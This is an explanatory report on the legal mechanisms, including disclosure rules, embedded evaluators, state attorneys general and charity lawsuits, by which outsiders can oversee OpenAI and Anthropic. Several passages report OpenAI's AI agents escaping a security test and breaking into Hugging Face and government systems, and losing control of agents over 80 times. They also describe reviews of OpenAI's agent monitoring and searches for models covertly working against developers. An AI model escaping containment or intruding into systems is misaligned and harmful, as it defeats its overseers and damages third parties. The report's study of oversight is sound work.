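OpenAI Group's first public-benefit statement may not be due until October 2027, two years after the restructuring. Both OpenAI Group and Anthropic owe their statements only to stockholders. But since Anthropic's listing, anyone can become a stockholder by buying a single share, so its statement will go to many people and is very unlikely to stay private.

### Inspecting the books

A stockholder who wants more than the statement can turn to section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets any stockholder, however small, inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. They can normally get only a defined set of documents, including:

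- the minutes of board and committee meetings;
- the materials directors received for their decisions;
- three years of annual financial statements;
- the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence.

Before the change, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records were inadequate. Now a stockholder who wants emails generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are necessary.

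Board materials could still reveal a lot, such as a request from safety staff to the directors for three more months of testing. But a stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing first needs a credible basis for suspecting it, and the company can insist that whatever it hands over stays confidential. The public may see nothing unless the stockholder later sues.

A stockholder's purpose in asking for company records must also relate to their interest as a stockholder. Charles Pillsbury, who opposed the Vietnam War, bought shares in Honeywell in 1969 because it made fragmentation bombs, then asked for its stockholder list and weapons records. Honeywell was a Delaware corporation based in Minnesota. In 1971 Minnesota's Supreme Court refused his request because he had bought the shares to press his political views and not as an investment. A stockholder in Anthropic who asked about safety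 would have a better argument than Pillsbury, since the public benefit is one of the interests Anthropic's directors must balance. Courts have had few chances to rule on that argument.

### What a listed company must publish

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus. Afterwards it must publish regular financial reports, prompt notices of certain major events, and a yearly account of executives' pay. It must also disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, executive or large stockholder has a material interest. Anyone can read these disclosures for free, and investors can sue over materially false statements.

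Apart from the governance terms, Anthropic's prospectus revealed most about its finances. According to a detailed review by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It lost more than $80 billion in the first half of the year, but $72 billion of this came from revaluing notes and other financing instruments as the company's value rose.

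The computing contracts bear more directly on the mission. The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, reported from the draft that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Of this, $252 billion will go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. (Zvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.) Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so it has promised these three suppliers about seven times its annual sales. These commitments put pressure on directors to keep revenue growing quickly, and outsiders can now see that pressure before it affects any particular decision.

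By Zvi's reading, the prospectus also shows where Anthropic does not intend to compromise. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its AI to build better AI, and it will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also found that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and presents Anthropic as much like a normal company. This is to be expected in a document for investors, because securities law requires a company to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor. Harm to everyone else therefore belongs in the filing only if it could affect the company's value.

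OpenAI Group is still private, so it does not have to publish the information that listed companies must disclose, including ownership, accounts, major contracts and deals with insiders. Tallarita argued in 2024 that AI companies with a social mission should disclose this information voluntarily. He thought public scrutiny was an imperfect substitute for legal enforcement but far better than the secrecy at the time.

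### What came out in court

OpenAI's critics learned much more about its insiders' financial interests from Musk's failed lawsuit than from anything OpenAI had published. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The three largest were worth about $2.6 billion in total at the end of 2025: $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt*, 2026). Altman owns no OpenAI stock directly, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The trial also revealed that OpenAI's president,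 Greg Brockman, has a stake in the company worth $30 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth 30b* (2026).

A holding does not prove self-dealing. Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, which is small compared with the company's $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI and trivial compared with his fortune. OpenAI Report Card, from campaigners against OpenAI, puts the deal at $20 billion and also lists Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders. Helion is the more serious case. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for the deal as a good one. When Helion signed an agreement to supply OpenAI with energy in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides". Both statements may well be true, but recusing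 himself from the final agreement did not undo his earlier recommendation, and outsiders could not tell how much he stood to gain from it until they saw the list.

Some of this was public before the trial. Reddit's securities filings disclosed Altman's former stake in the company, so Reuters could value it at more than $600 million on the day Reddit listed. The public learned about this conflict at OpenAI from the filings of its business partner. If OpenAI lists, the rules on insiders' deals would probably cover an agreement like Helion's. Ten Republican attorneys general have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before it lists.

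Disclosure through a lawsuit depends on someone having the means and will to sue, and on the parties not settling. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that, according to a court filing by OpenAI's lawyers, Musk wrote to Brockman two days before the trial to gauge his interest in a settlement. If they had settled, the list might never have become public.

### Researchers inside the companies

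Documents show only what a company recorded or chose to report. An embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside an AI company, can look at unreleased models, training data and internal records. Interest in embedded evaluators grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

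Anthropic has so far gone further by giving six people from METR company hardware, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

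Other evaluators reviewing Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of the company's risk reports, and it needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An auditor who fears losing a larger contract has a reason to soften a finding, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review.

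In July and August, two researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and the researchers could not disclose on their own where any redactions had been made, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

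OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.

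Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If one of them told Apollo that managers had cut a safety test short to meet a launch date, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can at least see where the evidence has gaps.

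Critics say OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. OpenAI had accused them of improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and employees who speak to the new assessors will remember that accusation, whether or not it was fair.

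Critics are right that four short projects with approved contacts are not the employee-like access promised in September. OpenAI was not required to offer even that much, since the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, which includes outside assessment, is voluntary. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

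### State safety laws

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers, whatever their legal form, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a major new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Charities' tax returns and benefit statements do not have to contain any of this. Developers report serious safety incidents to a state office, which does not publish the individual reports. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

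### Whether an outsider would have known in time

Suppose the directors of an AI company learn in March 2027 that a new model needs three more months of safety tests. Waiting would cost $5 billion in sales, so they release it in April. A charity's tax return for that year might not appear until November 2028, and the form has no line for such a decision. The company could issue its next benefit statement as late as two years after the last one, and the statement would contain the directors' own assessment. A stockholder might eventually obtain the board papers, but would first need to find grounds for suspicion, and by then the model would be on sale. Securities law does not generally require advance notice of a product release. California's safety disclosures would come out with the model and would describe the tests the company had done, but not necessarily those it had skipped.

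An embedded evaluator would have the best chance of learning of the request in March. METR's terms at Anthropic allow it to publish findings about the company's practices, so it could warn the public if it heard about the request and published quickly. OpenAI's assessors are less likely to catch such a decision because, as Zvi notes, none of their four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

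Outsiders have a better chance of spotting a slower change, especially one that investors demand in writing. In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit business. Journalists reported the condition that autumn, before OpenAI announced its restructuring plan. A listed company generally has to file its material contracts, so a similar condition at Anthropic would probably become public. If OpenAI accepted another one while it was still private, outsiders would again have to rely on a leak.

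## The attorney general as the public's representative

An attorney general, who is elected in both California and Delaware, can demand a charity's internal papers, question its directors under oath and sue them on the public's behalf. The OpenAI Foundation answers to Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. Anthropic has never been a charity, so these powers do not extend to it.

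### Why an official has the power

In England the Crown claimed to protect subjects who could not protect themselves, and its attorney general sued when someone misused a charitable gift. The American states took over this practice. Leaving these suits to the attorney general saves charities the cost of fighting many of them and lets one person settle a dispute for everyone. If a poor family could sue a trustee for lending a charity's money to his brother and then accept a settlement, another family might sue him over the same loan a month later. A settlement with the attorney general normally ends the matter.

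The drawback is that the public depends on one person's discretion. Courts very rarely order an attorney general to bring a case, so an official who is busy, or who thinks the directors were right, can decline to pursue a suspected breach.

### Powers in California and Delaware

California has set out its attorney general's powers in detail. Section 12598 of the Government Code gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. It also lets the office recover its legal costs from defendants in enforcement cases. Related sections allow the attorney general to:

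- investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purpose, even if the charity comes from another state, as long as it does business or holds assets in California (section 12588);
- summon directors and staff to testify and bring records, with an order that has the force of a subpoena (sections 12589 and 12590);
- sue to make a charity and its directors comply (section 12591);
- bring such a suit up to ten years after the claim arose (section 12596).

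An attorney general who opposed OpenAI's restructuring could have asked a judge to stop it, but could not have vetoed it. A special California statute requires nonprofit hospitals to get the attorney general's consent before selling themselves, but no such statute covers AI laboratories. The threat of a suit is still powerful, because few investors will put billions of dollars into a deal that a court might later undo.

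Delaware has much less legislation on charities than California and, unlike California, does not keep a register of them. Its attorney general relies mainly on powers that judges have recognised, and uses them in the Court of Chancery, which also hears the state's corporate cases. The best-known example involves the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware charity that owned the Hughes Aircraft Company. Hughes was the institute's only trustee and died in 1976 without a clear successor. The attorney general went to court over who should run the institute, and in 1984 the court appointed a new board.

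The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

### The coalition's petition and OpenAI's reply

The Californian coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plan asked Bonta to use these powers. Its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. Five weeks later, after abandoning the plan to end the nonprofit's control, OpenAI answered in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

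| Issue | The coalition, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | A charity that operates in California holds all its assets in charitable trust | Even if so, nobody diverted any assets; the court in Musk's lawsuit would decide whether his donations created an enforceable trust |
| Transfer of assets to a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 | Staff, research and computing power left the charity, which was lawful only because the charity's board kept control | The charity received a stake worth as much as the assets, by an independent valuation, and kept control |
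| The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 | Investors and staff forced the board to take him back, so its control had failed | Nearly all employees supported him, and the board then added five independent directors |
| Private profit | Microsoft would get 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49%; the charity would get 2% until Microsoft reached a cap | Investors knew that the mission came before profit, and OpenAI had to offer employees a stake to attract them |
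| Change of purpose in 2020 | OpenAI dropped its aim of open-sourcing technology, so it could not use earlier donations for the new purpose | No specific answer |
| Remedy | Stop the restructuring, value the assets and give them to independent charities | The nonprofit is keeping control, so there is no conversion to stop and no reason to move the assets |

OpenAI did not flatly deny that it held its assets in trust. It mainly argued that the charity had lost nothing because it received fair value in 2019. But receiving fair value preserves a charity's wealth, not necessarily its ability to pursue its purpose. For example, if a charity that exists to run a safe ferry swaps the ferry for shares of equal value in a shipping company, it is as wealthy as before, but whether it can still pursue its purpose depends on how much control it has over the ships.

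For this reason, the events of November 2023 were the coalition's best evidence. The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last a week. OpenAI called it outrageous to suggest that employees had backed him for the sake of their shares, and many of them may well have been sincere. Whatever the employees' motives, the charity's directors had failed to use their most important power effectively.

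The argument about open-sourcing was weaker, because the original certificate promised only to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable". OpenAI's position on the remedy was also stronger. The coalition relied on the example of health insurers and hospitals that became for-profit businesses in the 1990s. OpenAI pointed out that the statute behind those cases covers only health facilities, and that its nonprofit was no longer giving up control.

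The two sides also disagreed about whether a California official had authority over a Delaware charity. The coalition cited a 2012 California appeals court decision supporting that authority. OpenAI declined to argue the point while it was cooperating with both states. No court ruled on the petition, because Bonta negotiated with OpenAI instead of suing.

### The memorandum of October 2025

The result was a memorandum of understanding, dated 27 October 2025, between Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The signed text, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), has 28 numbered paragraphs. Jennings announced similar conditions for Delaware the next day.

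In its memorandum with Bonta, OpenAI conceded the question of jurisdiction, which it had avoided in May. It agreed that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California," and the memorandum describes the nonprofit as subject to California's charity statute. OpenAI also agreed that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties under Delaware law to the charity, its mission and its "public beneficiaries." This language is stronger than a charter on a website, but Bonta and OpenAI are the only parties, and the memorandum gives members of the public no way to enforce it.

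#### Safety before profit

Paragraph 8, the most important condition, removes the balancing duty on safety and security questions, where OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. Suppose again that a new model needs three more months of tests and that waiting would cost $5 billion. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $5 billion against the risk to the public, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore it.

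The directors could still argue that delay would harm the mission itself, for instance because a less careful competitor would get ahead. The rule also applies only if they recognise the question as one of safety. The memorandum includes all the safety committee's decisions in that category but does not otherwise define it. Not For Private Gain, the group that opposed the original plan, regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. If the company paid for a campaign against a safety law, its directors might treat the expense as an ordinary business matter and balance the mission against profit.

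#### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. As Not For Private Gain describes it, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. If votes follow equity and the Foundation objects, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. That majority would be hard to assemble, though a director who repeatedly blocked profitable releases might give investors a reason to do so.

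The Foundation also has to approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company and any new class of shares that could vote for directors. All these rights come with a special class of stock, Class N. The Foundation's board may give up that stock.

#### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all of the Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other members can sit on both the Foundation's and the Group's boards. Part of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot tell exactly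 how far that authority extends.

A commentator in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", but wanted to know how far the two boards would overlap. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The one well-known attempt, Altman's dismissal, supports his view more than it refutes it. But the committee's power to halt a release is narrower and easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, since staff are less likely to revolt over a delayed product.

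#### Notice, meetings and reports

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review such a transaction, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. If he objects, he has about three weeks to prepare a case and ask a judge to intervene, because the notice does not give him a veto.

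Senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Neither side has to publish anything about these meetings, but OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware's statute would let it report only every two years, and only to stockholders. The memorandum sets no standard for measuring progress.

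Delaware's conditions are mostly the same as California's. Jennings requires OpenAI Group to use the principles in the OpenAI charter, while California requires it to publish the charter, which describes the principles it will use. OpenAI therefore cannot simply take the charter off its website, even though it issued new principles in April 2026. Only California's conditions cover the location of the headquarters.

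#### What follows a breach

The memorandum does not set a penalty for breaking it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta's decision not to object was conditional on the accuracy and completeness of what OpenAI had told him, and he kept all his other legal rights.

If the Foundation let OpenAI Group change its mission without giving notice, Bonta could ask the court to enforce the memorandum, sue the Foundation's directors under charity law for failing in their duties, or both. If it turned out that OpenAI had withheld an important fact in 2025, he could also argue that his promise not to object no longer held. It would now be hard to undo the restructuring on that basis, because investors have bought shares and made plans relying on it.

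### Compliance after one year

The clearest test of compliance was the requirement that, within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on aligning language models. He does not sit on OpenAI Group's board.

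Jennings' condition required only two directors outside the company's board, so his appointment clearly satisfied it. California's condition, which requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit), is less clear. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer does not qualify. But it could equally mean anyone on the board when the year ends, and appointing a new director with no ties to the business serves the condition's purpose better than moving an existing one.

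The OpenAI Report Card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives who joined in July 2026. The critics who wrote the report card had warned Attorney General Bonta in May that the structure lacked enough safeguards for independent oversight. They suspect that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack.

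His appointment may have both brought good publicity and improved the board. But two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the other nine, who must decide as Foundation directors whether to restrain a company they also direct. The memorandum addresses this conflict with annual training on their duties, given by the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain raised another conflict, which would affect even a completely separate board. The Foundation holds a right to additional shares that takes effect only if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation therefore has a financial reason to favor speed when its committee decides whether to stop a release.

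The report card also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the attack. The dissolutions are relevant to the mission, but the critics are wrong to say that the memorandum requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource the safety committee. The nearest provision requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably requests. The Foundation's directors have to make the request, and most of them are also directors of OpenAI Group, which would bear the cost.

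### The inquiries of 2025 and 2026

Bonta and Jennings used charity law most openly while they were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. In September 2025 they wrote to its board about reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*, they reminded the board that they were reviewing its plan, invoked its charitable mission and told it to "amplify safety". They could apply this pressure without a new chatbot statute because OpenAI wanted a favorable decision from both of them.

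The inquiries that followed mostly relied on consumer law:

- In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about advertising, users' data, and its dealings with children and older people, as described by Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. These are consumer protection subjects, and most of the officials have no special role in supervising OpenAI as a charity.
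- In August, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack and stop the kind of testing that led to it until it could show that such tests were safe. They cited consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- In September, Bonta opened an investigation into the attack, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) presents it as an inquiry into cybersecurity and compliance with California law, with no reference to charitable duties.
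- Delaware's Department of Justice had served its own subpoena by early November, as reported by Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Jennings enforces both charity law and consumer law, and a subpoena about the attack could rest on either.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape, missed signs that they had already done so, and misled the public about its safeguards. The suit is based not on charity law but on public nuisance and unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

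The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which cautions that an incident is not necessarily a successful attack. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested the allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

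An attorney general has good reasons to prefer consumer law here. Bonta has to prove only that the company's practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading, or that they created a nuisance, not that any director acted disloyally or carelessly. The same claims would work against Anthropic or Google, whatever their legal form. They also reach OpenAI Group directly, while a charity case would start with what the Foundation's directors did or failed to do.

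But consumer law does not address OpenAI's charitable obligations, which set it apart from its rivals. Bonta blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." If directors had knowingly made that choice, they would have broken the rule in paragraph 8. OpenAI also promised in the memorandum to keep reducing risks to "teens and others" while developing AI, and to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. Bonta has up to ten years to bring a charity case, in which he could examine what the safety committee knew about the tests, whether it considered stopping them and whether commercial pressure affected its decision.

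The choice of law also changes the Foundation's position. In a typical charity case, the attorney general tries to recover money for the charity, but here the Foundation is a defendant, and any penalty it pays would come out of assets it holds for the public.

### Staff and money

Most states could not supervise a charity of this size. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, a 2016 survey of state charity offices for Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, Cindy Lott and colleagues counted about 355 full-time staff nationwide. Of the jurisdictions, 31% had less than one full-time equivalent employee doing this work, and only 19% had ten or more. The country had over a million charities, or roughly 3,000 per staff member.

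The survey is ten years old, and its averages are weak evidence of how states handle their most prominent cases. Jennings' review of OpenAI took more than a year, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Bonta's complaint names eight lawyers from his office, more than many states had to oversee all their charities in 2016. Both offices evidently found enough people for a dispute that newspapers covered every week.

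Routine supervision will probably be harder. The Foundation pays for experts only when it gives notice of a major transaction. If Bonta's staff want to know whether the safety committee properly reviewed an ordinary release, they have to ask the right questions at a quarterly meeting and understand the answers, and his office bears the cost. Most breaches of a mission to develop AI safely would arise in such decisions rather than in transactions that require notice.

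### Votes and the Hershey Trust

An elected official also has reasons to favor voters over a charity's beneficiaries. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, measures what this may have cost in one case. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune in trust for a school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held about 31% of the Hershey Company's shares and more than three-quarters of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth depended on this one company.

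In July 2002 news broke that the trustees wanted to sell the company and spread their investments. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, was running for governor at the time. He went to court against the sale, arguing that it would harm the local community, and won a temporary order in September. The trustees then gave up the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

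Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which estimates how a share price would normally have moved given the rest of the market and attributes any difference from the actual movement to the news. They found that the plan to sell had raised the price by over 25% and that its cancellation had lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost the company's stockholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million lost by the trust that could have gone to the children's school. They concluded that Fisher's intervention had hurt the charity he was supposed to protect.

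Share prices, however, measure only what owners gain. If a buyer had been willing to pay more because it planned to close factories in Hershey, some of the owners' gain would have been a loss to the town, where the school's pupils also live. This is also a single case, and Fisher might have opposed the sale in a year without an election. But his legal duty was to the trust's charitable purpose, and the people with the most to fear from the sale were adults who could vote in November, unlike most of the children who might one day attend the school.

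OpenAI's mission has no share price, so nobody can calculate a similar figure for Bonta's decisions. The memorandum's opening recitals do mention local interests, including jobs, tax revenue and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to California, and its first condition keeps both headquarters in the state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed the commitment to stay alongside charitable assets and safety among the concessions he had secured.

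The state also has a large financial interest in the industry. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite the state's dependence on AI money. By then, however, the attack had become a public scandal and many other states were already acting, so the lawsuit tested his independence less than one over a quieter breach would have.

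### A state official and a worldwide public

Jennings may legally represent all of humanity, but only Delawareans elect her. This mismatch matters least when everyone needs the same protection. Bonta's complaint describes attacks on foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and IBTimes UK reports that it also mentions Australian government websites. If a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to secure its tests, people in Canberra would be as safe from the next escape as people in Fresno, without having to persuade their own officials to act.

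The mismatch is more serious when protecting everyone conflicts with benefiting one state. Suppose OpenAI offered to keep 5,000 jobs in California if Bonta agreed to a weaker safety committee. Californians would get the jobs and share the added risk with billions of people who would get nothing. There is no evidence that Bonta made such a trade in 2025, but he negotiated with OpenAI in private, and people outside California had no vote on the result.

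## Private lawsuits to enforce a charity's purpose

People who think an attorney general has bargained badly with a charity, or ignored a breach, can seldom sue in the official's place. American courts generally hold that a person who might benefit from a charity has no standing to enforce its purpose on that basis alone. The exceptions mostly favor people close to the charity, and Elon Musk relied on one when he took OpenAI to trial in 2026. These rules cover charities, so they do not apply to Anthropic.

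### Why courts keep the public out

Writing for New Hampshire's Supreme Court in *In re Trust of Mary Baker Eddy*, Donovan (2019) quotes the usual justification for limiting these suits from *Hooker v. Edes Home*, a 1990 District of Columbia decision. Members of a large and constantly shifting class cannot show an interest of their own, and suits by any number of them would harass the trustees and use up the trust's money. Lawyers add that separate plaintiffs might win conflicting orders about the same decision.

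Harassing lawsuits could be a problem even though suing costs an ordinary person far more than they could gain from it. The few who sued anyway would often have another motive, such as hurting a competitor or extracting a settlement. OpenAI's beneficiaries are also so numerous that even very rare suits would add up. If one person in a million sued, the Foundation would face 8,000 cases. At $1 million each, defending them would cost $8 billion, or about 5% of the Foundation's $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights.

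Conflicting orders are less of a problem, because a court can combine cases about the same decision, or let one plaintiff represent a class and bind its members to the result.

Whether litigation wastes charitable money depends on the size of the charity. Spending $20 million to defend one serious suit would use up Ruth's $100,000 bequest two hundred times over, but it would cost the Foundation only about 0.01% of the value of its OpenAI holdings. The Foundation could easily afford a few such cases, which weakens the argument for giving the attorney general the sole right to sue, though there is still good reason to limit who else can.

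### Directors who sue their colleagues

In 1961 most of the board of an osteopathic college in Los Angeles decided to seek approval for the college as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. They argued that the college held its assets, worth over $1.5 million, for training osteopaths, who especially emphasize muscles and bones and treatment by hand. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided that it would not be "detrimental to the public interest". He refused to sue and did not let the three trustees sue in the state's name.

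In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, California's Supreme Court let a suit by trustees go ahead. Traynor (1964), writing for the majority, reasoned that the fear of harassing lawsuits does not apply to trustees, because they are few, have a duty to manage the charity, and are in the best position to notice a breach. The attorney general would have to be a party and could speak for the public. One justice dissented because he read the statutes as letting only the attorney general bring such suits.

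The court ruled that the three could sue and that their complaint described a breach, but it did not decide whether the breach had happened. The college never went back to osteopathy, and it later became the medical school of the University of California, Irvine.

Traynor also found that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, and serving the public interest in some other way is not enough. By this reasoning, the jobs and tax revenue mentioned in California's memorandum with OpenAI could not excuse a departure from OpenAI's purpose. But the distinction is much less useful for a purpose as broad as benefiting all of humanity than for one like training osteopaths, because almost anything in the public interest arguably benefits humanity.

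A director who sues may lose their seat. Debra Turner was on the board of a foundation created by her late partner, Conrad Prebys. She opposed a $15 million settlement with his disinherited son, and in May 2017 she sued her four fellow directors over it. That November the four nominated one another for re-election, and nobody nominated her. Two lower courts held that losing her seat ended her right to continue the case.

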